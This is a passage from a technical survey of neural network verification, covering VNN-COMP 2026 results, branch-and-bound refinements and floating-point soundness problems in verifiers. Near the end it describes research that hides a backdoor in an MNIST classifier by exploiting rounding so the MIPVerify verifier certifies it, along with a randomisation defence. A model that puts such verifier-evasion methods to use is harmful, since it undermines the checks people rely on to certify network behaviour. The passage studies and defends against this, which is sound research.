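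Two tools in the 2026 competition used only part of this combination. SuperSimple, which its developer built as a baseline, runs an attack, then bound propagation, and stops without an answer if both are inconclusive. SobolBox estimates the output range by sampling and local optimisation, with no certifying step, and reports that a property holds if the estimated range contains no violation. Its developer acknowledges that these answers are unsound, since the estimated range may be too narrow.

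### The 2026 competition

VNN-COMP gives every tool the same questions on Amazon cloud machines of equal cost. In 2026, eleven teams entered 13 tools. The 30 benchmarks contained 3,618 questions about 553 networks, ranging in size from about 100 parameters to 138 million. They still included the ACAS Xu networks, along with image classifiers, malware detectors and models of power grids.

A correct answer earned 10 points, a timeout earned 0, and a wrong answer lost 150. Ladner and colleagues scaled the scores on each benchmark so that the best tool received 100, then added up each tool's scaled scores across benchmarks. Speed affected the scores only when a tool exceeded the time limit.

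| Place | Tool | Main methods |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | Bound propagation, branch and bound, cuts, MILP for smaller networks |
| 2 | vibecheck | Bound propagation, zonotopes, star sets, MILP, branch and bound |
| 3 | PyRAT | Zonotopes, branch and bound on inputs or units |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | Clause learning with bounds on the network |
| 5 | NNV | Sampling, then star sets |
| 6 | CORA | Zonotopes, splits of inputs and units |
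| 7 | Bright | Bound propagation, branch and bound, MILP for some subproblems |
| 9 | SuperSimple | Attack and bound propagation, no branching |
| 12 | SobolBox | Sampling and local optimisation |

Zonotopes and star sets are ways to represent a set of values that, unlike a box, record how the values depend on each other.

None of the 13 tools relied mainly on a MILP solver, but three of the first seven used one for part of the work. NeuralSAT, which is structured like an SMT solver, came fourth without any tuning for individual benchmarks. It combines conflict-driven clause learning with bounds on the network and uses Gurobi to solve LPs. Marabou did not take part, and it still lacked this kind of clause learning in 2024.

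The rankings are an imperfect comparison because tools could skip benchmarks. SuperSimple finished ahead of ACT and nnenum, which use more elaborate search, but it attempted every benchmark, while ACT entered 14 and nnenum 12. Bright came seventh after entering only 11. The size of the largest networks can also mislead. VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, accounted for only 18 questions, and a network's inclusion in a benchmark doesn't mean that any tool solved its questions.

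The rules also can't fully separate proofs from good guesses, because a tool's report that a property holds counts as correct unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. SobolBox can therefore earn points for claims it hasn't proved. NNV also has a method for large networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees.

Stanley Bak and Doug Wehbe of Stony Brook University created the runner-up, vibecheck, in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. Bak's older verifier nnenum, which he entered with Wehbe and a third colleague, came eleventh. Nnenum ran on CPUs alone, so the gap may partly reflect the hardware.

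### Why a threshold is easier than a tight range

For every question in the competition, a verifier must decide whether a violation exists. To show that none does, a verifier using branch and bound can close a subproblem as soon as its bound rules out a violation, however loose that bound is. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the whole search as finding, on each path down the tree, the first subproblem that can be closed.

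The two-layer example shows how much the threshold matters. The output v is always 0, but the first bound is 0.5. If the search splits the first unit, the inactive branch has the bound 0. In the active branch h₁ = x, so

v ≤ (1 − α)x + α(1 − x)/2,

and α = ⅔ gives a bound of ⅓ whatever x is. This assumes that the verifier keeps the limits on the second unit's pre-activation that it computed at the start. Splitting the second unit as well reduces the bound to 0 in both new branches.

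| Claim to prove | Subproblems examined |
|---|---|
| v < 1 | 1 |
| v < 0.4 | 3 |
| v < 0.1 | 5 |

A range estimate with δ = 0.1 requires the last of these proofs for one end of the range and a second such proof for the other. But a robustness question may have a wide margin, and the verifier doesn't have to compute that margin exactly.

Any of the complete verifiers could replace the solver in Sherlock's loop, since each call checks whether an output can reach û + δ. The competition results don't show how well the verifiers would do there, because the competitions use thresholds that the benchmark designers chose. A tool that decides a property with a wide margin in a second may take hours to tighten a range by the last 0.001.

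### Clipping the inputs

The ⅓ in the example comes from outdated bounds. Once the first unit is active, x ≥ 0, so the second unit's pre-activation −x can't be positive and the unit outputs 0. A verifier that recalculated its intermediate bounds wouldn't need the second split. But hidden units usually far outnumber outputs, and recalculating all their bounds in every subproblem takes too long. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) reports that existing implementations therefore compute these bounds once and keep them fixed.

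Their method updates the bounds without repeating the whole backward pass. CROWN has already expressed each unit's bound as a linear function of the inputs. If the set of inputs shrinks, the verifier only needs to find the worst input for the same function in the smaller set. For a network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 units, this took 0.3 seconds per subproblem, while full propagation could take 10 seconds.

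The constraints that shrink the input set come from the search. Some are splits, such as x ≥ 0, and others come from the bound on the output. In the running example, suppose we want to know whether y can reach 1.9. The upper line y ≤ 1.5 + 0.5x rules this out for every x below 0.8, so the verifier only needs to consider inputs from 0.8 to 1. Both units are stable on that interval, so the next bound is exact.

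Zhou and colleagues apply the constraints in two ways. Relaxed clipping shrinks the input box to the smallest box that contains every allowed point. If x₁ and x₂ lie in [−1, 1] and a split requires x₁ + x₂ ≤ −1, then neither input can exceed 0, because the other is at least −1. For a unit with the pre-activation x₁ + x₂ + 0.5, the upper limit falls from 2.5 on the original box to 0.5 on the smaller one, so the unit remains unstable.

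Complete clipping keeps the constraint instead of a box around it. It finds an upper limit of −0.5, so the unit is inactive. Bounding each unit this way is a small LP, which the method solves by choosing a multiplier like β. With a single constraint, sorting a list of candidate values gives the exact optimum. With several, the method adjusts one multiplier at a time. The GPU version took 0.0028 seconds per round, compared with 2.47 seconds for Gurobi limited to ten iterations, with similar accuracy.

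Clipping reduced the number of subproblems by up to 96%, though it makes each one take somewhat longer. The method is part of the α,β-CROWN version that won VNN-COMP in 2025.

### Linking a few units

Clipping tightens the limits on single units, but the relaxation can remain loose even when those limits are exact. In the two-layer example, l and u were already exact, and the bound was still 0.5. An inequality that links two units, such as h₁ ≤ g, removes that error. Methods that compute such inequalities for every unit give tight bounds but are slow on large networks.

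Shmuel and Katz's method generates inequalities that link units, but only for a few of them. It first computes ordinary bounds for single units, then uses a branching rule to pick the units whose relaxation seems to loosen the bounds most. It generates inequalities that link these units, uses them to tighten the bounds, and repeats. A verifier would usually split such units, so tightening their bounds first can avoid many splits.

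They built this into Marabou and tested it on fully connected MNIST classifiers. The modified version solved 49% more questions than Marabou alone, in 17% less time. The comparison covered only methods within Marabou, so it doesn't show whether the idea would help a GPU verifier that already uses cutting planes.

### Looking ahead before a split

A poor split near the top of the tree wastes computation because the problem it failed to solve remains in both branches. α,β-CROWN's usual rule, called FSB, makes a shortlist of units, tries splitting each one and compares the resulting bounds. Davis and colleagues' method looks one level further. For each unit on the shortlist, it simulates the split, then a second split in both branches, and restores the original state. It does this only for the first five levels or rounds of branching, then returns to FSB, which is faster.

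The score should reward splits that help in both branches. Marabou scores a split as *ab*/(*a* + *b* + 1), where *a* and *b* are the numbers of other units whose states it settles in the two branches. A split that settles five units in each branch scores 2.3, while one that settles nine in one branch and one in the other scores only 0.8.

Trial splits can also yield facts about the whole subproblem. If a unit is active in both branches of a split, it is active throughout the subproblem, because the branches cover all cases. Davis and colleagues used this in Marabou but not in α,β-CROWN, where they call it unsound because a split can loosen the bounds. Loosening makes such findings rarer, but the bounds are still valid, so a unit proven active in both branches would still be active throughout the subproblem.

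The gains varied widely between benchmarks:

| Verifier and benchmark | Questions | Solved before | Solved with lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marabou, NAP (BaBSR rule) | 235 | 30 | 47 |
| Marabou, NN4Sys (BaBSR rule) | 120 | 80 | 80 |
| Marabou, NN4Sys (Marabou's own rule) | 120 | 82 | 94 |
| Marabou, four MNIST networks (BaBSR rule) | 2,000 | 1,082 | 1,101 |
| α,β-CROWN, six image networks | 1,072 | 617 | 619 |

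NAP contains questions about patterns of active units, and NN4Sys contains networks for computer systems. The headline gain of 57% comes from the first row, but it depends heavily on the settings. Looking ahead five levels solved 47 questions, while looking ahead four, six or eight levels solved 36. A gain of about 20% is therefore a safer estimate for that benchmark.

In α,β-CROWN, lookahead mainly saved time. It made the verifier 15% to 24% faster on average on questions that needed branching and had no violation. Because lookahead adds work, it saves time only when the search is long. With lookahead, Marabou took 66 seconds instead of 538 on one hard question, but 2.5 seconds instead of 0.2 on an easy one.

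Ren and colleagues save time in another way, by skipping levels of the tree. The bound usually improves with every split, so their method splits several units at once and checks only the result. If it can close that subproblem, it searches back along the path for the earliest subproblem it can also close, since earlier subproblems cover more cases. On 500 questions about image classifiers, this reduced the average time by 17% to 30%.

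### Merging units before solving a MILP

All these methods analyse the original network, but it can also be replaced with a smaller one whose output range contains the original range. Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal (2020), in *Abstraction based Output Range Analysis for Neural Networks*, merge groups of units within a layer and give the merged units intervals as weights. The result, which they call an interval neural network, can produce many outputs for one input because each weight may take any value in its interval.

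The weight interval between two merged units must cover all the original weights between the groups they replace. Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal also multiply this interval by the size of the first group, because one merged unit replaces all the units in that group. For example, two units that each output 1 with output weight 1 contribute 2 in total, but one merged unit with weight 1 would contribute only 1.

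In the running example, merging the two hidden units gives one unit with an input weight between −1 and 1. The output weights are 2 and 1, so the merged output weight lies between 2 and 4. The merged unit outputs at most 1, so the computed range is [0, 4]. This range is safe but twice as wide as the true range, and wider than the [0, 3] from interval arithmetic. Merging discards the information about which input weight belongs to which output weight, and even solving the MILP exactly can't recover it.

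The MILP for the merged network is almost the same as the earlier encoding, but it uses the lower ends of the weight intervals in the constraint z ≥ a and the upper ends in z ≤ a + Mt. This works only if the values entering the unit are non-negative, because multiplying by a negative number reverses the order of the two ends. The network's inputs, unlike ReLU outputs, can be negative. For example, if two units have input weights −1 and −2 and each has output weight 1, the true output at x = −1 is 3. For the merged unit, the MILP requires z ≥ 2 and either z ≤ 1 or z ≤ 0. No z satisfies these constraints, so the MILP silently excludes this input and would report a maximum of 0 over [−1, 1]. Shifting the inputs to be non-negative and adjusting the biases would repair the encoding.

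Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal tested the method on an ACAS Xu network. Gurobi did not finish on the original network but solved the merged versions. Networks with more merged units gave tighter upper bounds but took much longer to solve. They grouped the units at random, and with the fewest merged units, the upper bound varied by a factor of two between groupings. They compared the merged networks only with each other, so the results don't show whether merging did better than interval arithmetic, which needs no MILP.

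### Training a network so that bounds are cheap

Some networks are easy to bound by design. If a function never decreases when an input increases, its smallest and largest values over a box lie at two opposite corners. Fingerhut and colleagues build a network as the difference F = F₊ − F₋ of two such monotone networks. They ensure monotonicity by allowing only non-negative weights and using activation functions that never decrease. For inputs between the corners p and q, the output always lies in

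[F₊(p) − F₋(q), F₊(q) − F₋(p)].

Computing this interval takes only two runs of the network, however many inputs it has. The running example can be written in this form with F₊(x) = 2 max(x, 0) and F₋(x) = min(x, 0), which gives the interval [0, 3]. Interval arithmetic gives the same result, and Fingerhut and colleagues show that this is always true for their networks. The architecture alone therefore doesn't make the bounds tighter.

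Training makes the intervals tighter. The same function can be written as a difference of monotone functions in many ways, and some give narrower intervals than others. Fingerhut and colleagues add the width of the interval, multiplied by a weight, to the training loss. For one test function, a weight of 0.01 reduced the width from 1.82 to 1.02 times the range found by sampling, with no loss of accuracy. A weight of 1 reduced it to 1.00 times that range, but the network then explained 93.9% of the variation, down from 98.5%. A heavy penalty pushes the network towards a flatter function, which is easier to bound but fits the data less well.

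They compared several methods on networks with eight layers trained on this function:

| Method | Width relative to sampled range | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Two runs of the network | 1.05 | 0.21 ms |
| Interval arithmetic | 1.05 | 2.35 ms |
| CROWN | 1.26 | 54 ms |
| CROWN with optimised slopes | 1.002 | 4,330 ms |

The advantage over CROWN depends on network depth and the function. In a separate test on two-layer networks, intervals were 5.9 times as wide as the sampled range, while zonotopes stayed within 8% of it.

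Unless it changes the function, training also can't make the interval narrower than the function's total variation, which is the sum of all its rises and falls along a path of increasing inputs. In the running example, y falls by 1 and then rises by 2, so any difference of monotone functions gives a width of at least 3, although the true range has width 2. Fingerhut and colleagues report that training came within 0.5% of the total variation. The total variation is close to the width of the true range only if the function rarely changes direction over the input set, which is more likely for small sets. Their experiments cover only regression tasks, and applying the method to an existing network requires training a new one to replace it.

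## How far can a computed range be trusted?

The proof that Sherlock's range contains every output treats the network as a function of real numbers and assumes that the MILP solver always answers correctly. But computers store most numbers in floating point, with a fixed number of significant bits, and round the result of each operation to a number they can store. This rounding makes the first assumption false and can also cause the solver to answer incorrectly, so a computed range can be wrong even if the theorems behind it are correct.

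### Three different computations

The theorems apply to a network that computes with exact real numbers, but the solver analyses that network using floating-point arithmetic. The deployed network then runs on other hardware, where it may add the same numbers in a different order or with fewer bits. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds hold for the real-valued network, and practically sound if they hold for the outputs the deployed network produces. In *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), they argue that a theoretically sound verifier may not be practically sound, and that no leading verifier they know of is practically sound.

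In the running example, the real-valued and deployed networks give exactly the same outputs because the network flips signs, doubles a number and adds 0, all of which binary floating point does without rounding. Changing the output weight from 2 to 0.3 would make most outputs inexact.

Rounding errors depend on the number format. One operation has a relative error of at most about 10⁻¹⁶ in double precision, 6 × 10⁻⁸ in single precision and 0.0005 in half precision. The error of a weighted sum with n terms is roughly at most n times this figure, multiplied by the sum of the terms' absolute values. For a unit with 300 inputs, that bound is 0.002% of the sum of absolute values in single precision and 15% in half precision. Errors usually cancel in part, so the typical error is much smaller. But *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) gives examples of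 robustness guarantees that hold in real arithmetic but fail in floating point, and the problem is worse in half precision.

The order of operations also affects the result. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) gives the example 10²⁰ + 2020 − 10²⁰. In double precision, working from left to right gives 0, because 2020 is too small to change 10²⁰. Subtracting 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first gives the correct answer, 2020. Parallel hardware can group the terms of a long sum in many ways, so the same network may give different outputs for the same input on different runs.

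### What a solver's tolerances allow

MILP solvers accept small constraint violations because rounding could otherwise make a correct solution look wrong. By default, Gurobi treats a constraint as satisfied if it is violated by at most 0.000001 (*FeasibilityTol*), and a binary variable as 0 or 1 if it is within 0.00001 of that value (*IntFeasTol*).

A large big-M constant magnifies the second tolerance. If M = 100,000 and the solver accepts t = 0.00001 as 0, the constraint z ≤ a + Mt allows z to exceed a by 1, when it should force z ≤ a. In the running example, with x = 1, t₁ = 0.00001 and t₂ = 0.99999, the constraints allow h₁ = 2 and h₂ = 1, so the solver could report an output of 5, although the true maximum is 2. Large constants caused false counterexamples of this kind in the vehicle collision queries of Bunel and colleagues.

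Users can set the tolerance for binary variables as low as 10⁻⁹, which reduces the slack in this example from 1 to 0.0001. Gurobi's documentation warns that lowering the tolerance often slows the solver considerably and helps little, and recommends the IntegralityFocus setting instead. Using a smaller M is better where possible. The running example needs only M = 1, which gives a slack of 0.00001 at the default tolerance.

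### Which errors are unsafe

A tolerance allows extra solutions and excludes none, so by itself it cannot lower the computed maximum. An upper bound becomes unsafe when the solver wrongly excludes a true solution.

| Error | Effect on the upper bound |
|---|---|
| The solver accepts a fractional t as 0 or 1 | Too high, or a false witness |
| The solver accepts a slightly violated constraint | Too high, or a false witness |
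| The solver calls a feasible subproblem infeasible | Possibly too low |
| Rounding lowers a subproblem's bound, so the solver discards it | Possibly too low |
| Rounding makes the limits on a pre-activation too narrow | Possibly too low |

Running the network on a witness shows whether the witness is false, but Sherlock's loop also needs a way to continue after finding a false one. Its termination proof assumes that each witness improves the network's true output by at least δ. In the example with M = 100,000, the loop could search for an output of 2.1, get x = 1, compute the true output of 2, and search for 2.1 again, repeating these steps forever.

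In the version that keeps a single search tree, the solver may also discard every subproblem with a bound below 5 after accepting a false output of 5. If the program then went back to a threshold of 2.1 and the solver exhausted the tree, outputs between 2.1 and 5 would still be possible. A safe program would return the solver's own upper bound or start a new search with a tighter M.

False reports of infeasibility are harder to detect, because the solver returns no input to test. The documentation of AIMMS, a modelling system that works with Gurobi, warns in *GUROBI MIP Integrality* that setting the tolerances too low may lead Gurobi to conclude falsely that a problem has no solution. If rounding shifts a constraint's value by 10⁻⁸ and the tolerance is 10⁻⁹, a true solution can appear to violate the constraint.

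If the total error had a known limit, adding that limit to u would restore the guarantee. But Gurobi's developers write in *Tolerances and Ill Conditioning* that they cannot mathematically prove that a solution returned for a MILP is truly optimal.

For an ordinary network, a wide margin between the computed bound and the limit makes a harmful error unlikely. Sherlock's upper bound of 3.00263 for the controller discussed earlier is almost 0.1 below a motor limit of 3.1, so only an exceptionally large rounding error would matter. If the limit were 3.00264, the margin would be only 0.00001, and a much smaller error could matter.

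### How Reluplex watches its rounding errors

Katz and colleagues chose floating point for Reluplex because exact arithmetic is usually at least ten times slower and a large network can require millions of pivots. Each pivot rewrites the equations in the tableau, so rounding errors can accumulate.

To limit rounding errors, Reluplex tries to avoid pivots that divide by very small numbers. After every 5,000 pivots, it also inserts the current values of the non-basic variables into the original equations, recalculates the basic variables and adds up the differences from their current values. If the total exceeds 10⁻⁶, it rebuilds the tableau from the original equations, usually with far fewer pivots than produced the faulty one, which introduces less error. Most of the ACAS Xu experiments needed at most two such repairs.

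Katz and colleagues say that these measures increase confidence but do not guarantee soundness. Between two checks, Reluplex could use an inaccurate equation to derive a false bound and close a branch that contains a solution. Rebuilding the tableau afterwards would not by itself reopen that branch.

### Verifiers that gave wrong answers

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), Jia and Rinard tested MIPVerify, the MILP tool of Tjeng and colleagues, on two image classifiers, one for MNIST digits and one for the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10. For each classifier, they took 32 images that MIPVerify had certified as robust and darkened them until MIPVerify could only just certify them. They then searched for permitted changes that altered the label when the network actually ran.

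They repeated the search for five ways of computing a convolution, all available in the software library PyTorch. The table shows how many of the 32 certificates they refuted for each one.

| Convolution method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| CPU, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| CPU, default | 3 | 12 |
| GPU, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| GPU, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| GPU, Winograd | 7 | 25 |

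The search found a counterexample to the certificate in 82 of 320 attempts. Of these, 32 came from running the network with the Winograd method, which is faster but less accurate than the others. The same certificate could therefore be false for one way of running the network while the search found no counterexample for another.

These images were chosen to have almost no margin, so the success rate is weak evidence about typical images. The search succeeded in all 35 cases where the correct class initially led by less than 8.3 × 10⁻⁷. In 18 of those, rounding had changed the label before the search began. The largest lead the search overcame was 0.00032.

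CROWN, which computes looser bounds, certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the darkened ones. Its looseness acted as an unintended safety margin, but this protection failed when Jia and Rinard designed the network themselves. It certified a small network that they built with a very thin margin, and they found counterexamples for all five convolution methods. Verifiers often merge a layer whose units are always active with the next layer, and the merged weights round differently from the original two steps.

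Jia and Rinard point out that requiring a minimum difference between the scores would not ensure that a certificate is reliable, because the designer of a network can multiply the scores by a large constant, which enlarges the rounding errors along with the margin. They also reject verifying a slightly larger input set than necessary, since no one knows how much larger it would have to be.

Zombori and colleagues produced much larger errors. They built a network in which two huge numbers cancel and leave a small one, as in the sum with 10²⁰. The order of addition determines whether the small number is lost, and the network behaves entirely differently with and without it. MIPVerify missed one of these two behaviours with all three solvers they tried (Gurobi, CPLEX and GLPK). When they spread the huge weights over 20 or 50 layers to make them less conspicuous, MIPVerify still failed on more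 than 90% of the networks at the smallest weight size tested and on all of them at larger sizes.

They then used the switch to hide a backdoor in an MNIST classifier. Slightly brightening one corner pixel made the classifier output the next digit. MIPVerify reported that permitted changes could cause an error on 4.38% of the test images, the same as for the original classifier, when the correct figure was 100%. Ordinary testing would not have revealed the backdoor either, because that pixel is black in every MNIST image.

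As a defence, Zombori and colleagues change every weight at random by a tiny relative amount, such as one part in a billion. This does not affect the accuracy of an ordinary network, but the huge numbers no longer cancel. The backdoor stops working in about half of the modified networks, and in the rest it still works but the verifier can detect it. For one such network, MIPVerify detected the backdoor on 98.3% of the test images. One can repeat the test with new random changes, or deploy the modified network instead of the original. Zombori and colleagues offer this defence only against their own attack and expect that other attacks are possible.

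Verifiers other than MIPVerify have the same problem. Szász and colleagues tested ten verifier configurations on networks built to exploit the way they are deployed, and each missed at least two of them. VNN-COMP is unlikely to expose such errors, because only a valid counterexample from another tool can refute a claim, and these can be very hard to find.

### Recomputing bounds safely

A solver can make rounding errors during its search and still lead to a reliable proof, provided that something else checks the result. This check is simple for an LP because the solver's upper bound corresponds to one multiplier per constraint. Multiplying each constraint by its multiplier and adding the results yields the bound.

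In the running example with M = 1, the bound y ≤ 2 comes from adding twice the inequality h₁ ≤ (x + 1)/2 to h₂ ≤ (1 − x)/2 and using x ≤ 1. Now suppose that rounding changes the first multiplier from 2 to 2.0001. Because h₁ is never negative,

y = 2h₁ + h₂ ≤ 2.0001h₁ + h₂ ≤ 1.50005 + 0.50005x ≤ 2.0001.

Multipliers of the right sign always give a valid bound if the limits on the variables are used to bound any terms that don't cancel. A program can therefore take the multipliers from a fast solver and recompute only the final sum, rounding every step upwards. The result, called a safe dual bound, is slightly looser but still valid. The program can show that a subproblem is infeasible in the same way, using multipliers that combine the constraints into a contradiction such as 0 ≤ −1.

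Jia and Rinard consider a MILP solver that uses directed rounding more practical than exact arithmetic. All the preparatory steps, including computing M and the limits on each pre-activation, must also round in the safe direction. Otherwise the solver would prove a bound for a mixed-integer program that doesn't correctly represent the network.

Exact solvers avoid rounding errors by using fractions instead of floating-point numbers. Jia and Rinard saw three obstacles to using them for neural networks. No one had measured how long the solvers would take, and they were unlikely to be fast enough. Existing verifiers did not compute the MILP's constants exactly. Finally, the result would apply only to a deployed network that also computes exactly, and Jia and Rinard knew of no deep learning library that supported this.

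### Proofs that another program can check

A certificate extends the check from one LP to the whole search. It records how the search divided the problem and gives multipliers for every subproblem it closed. In the earlier example with M = 10, the tree had seven nodes. A certificate for y < 2.1 needs multipliers only for the four nodes at the ends of the branches, plus the splits, which show that these four cover all values of t₁ and t₂. An independent checker recomputes four sums in exact arithmetic, without having to repeat the search or trust the solver. The checker can be a much shorter program than the solver.

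The same idea works for SMT solvers. Reluplex needed only one split to prove that y cannot reach 2.1, so a checker needs only the bound on y in each branch and the fact that the unit must be in one of the two states. In 2017, Katz and colleagues named externally checkable proofs as a goal, along with replaying floating-point solutions in exact arithmetic. Marabou can now produce such proofs for UNSAT answers.

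A certificate gets longer as the search does. Reluplex's proofs of the first ACAS Xu property averaged 37,000 splits, so a certificate for one of them could contain tens of thousands of separate arguments.

A valid certificate rules out solver errors, but only for the mixed-integer program that the solver received. If the constant M in that program is too small, the range can be wrong even though the certificate is valid, so the checker should also derive M and the other constants from the network's weights. Even then, the proof applies to the network computed in exact real arithmetic and does not cover rounding in the deployed network.

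### Covering the network as it runs

Outward rounding is the simplest way to make interval arithmetic reliable. The program rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up, so the interval always contains the real-valued result, but it may not contain the deployed network's result. Suppose a unit adds 10²⁰, −10²⁰ and 1. A verifier that adds them in this order gets [1, 1], which is correct for real numbers. A deployed network that computes 10²⁰ + 1 − 10²⁰ outputs 0, because floating-point arithmetic rounds 10²⁰ + 1 to 10²⁰.

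If the verifier had used the same order as the deployed network, outward rounding would have given [0, 16384], because the next number above 10²⁰ in double precision is 16,384 larger. This interval contains both 0 and 1. When the order is unknown, the general error formula from the start of this section covers every order, but here it gives an error bound of more than 60,000 in either direction. For ordinary weights, the formula gives a small error bound in single or double precision, which a verifier can add to the limits of each unit.

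Some verifiers already maintain rounding bounds of this kind for plain weighted sums. Jia and Rinard note that a different convolution method or a lower-precision chip can invalidate the resulting guarantees, so they ask developers to state which implementations a result covers. The 2026 work on Lipschitz-based certification presents a certifier whose conditions account for floating-point execution.

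Another option is to quantise the network in a way that removes rounding errors. Suppose every weight and every value passed between layers is a multiple of a fixed step, chosen so that each exact weighted sum is a multiple of 0.01. If the computed sum is always within 0.005 of the exact one, rounding it to the nearest multiple of 0.01 removes the error. The deployed network then computes exactly the function that the verifier analysed. In 2020, Jia and Rinard wrote that training and verifying quantised networks had been studied less than training and verifying real-valued ones.

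Tools designed to find faults in ordinary software can also verify the deployed program itself. They model each floating-point operation the way the program performs it. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) compares eight of these tools on 912 verification tasks. The table shows the five with the most correct answers when the test used models of the mathematical functions in CORE-MATH, a library that rounds its results correctly.

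| Tool | Correct | False alarm | Wrongly reported safe | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 375 | 69 | 0 | 468 |
| ESBMC | 131 | 0 | 0 | 781 |
| Pinaka | 112 | 24 | 0 | 776 |
| PeSCo | 48 | 0 | 10 | 854 |
| CPAChecker | 39 | 0 | 0 | 873 |

The best of these tools settled only 41% of the tasks correctly, and in 299 of its 375 correct answers it had found a fault. ESBMC proved 63 tasks safe and gave no wrong answers, but it ran out of time on 570 tasks and out of memory on 211. PeSCo wrongly declared ten tasks safe, which shows that a verifier that models the program in more detail can still make mistakes.

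Most neural network verifiers still use standard floating-point arithmetic, the faster option. Tsao and Talbot, in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, describe a significant gap between the theoretical soundness of current methods and their floating-point implementations. An engineer who needs a guarantee can narrow this gap by keeping the big-M constants tight, rerunning every witness on the deployed hardware, checking the final bounds with outward rounding, and leaving a margin larger than a computed limit on the network's rounding error.
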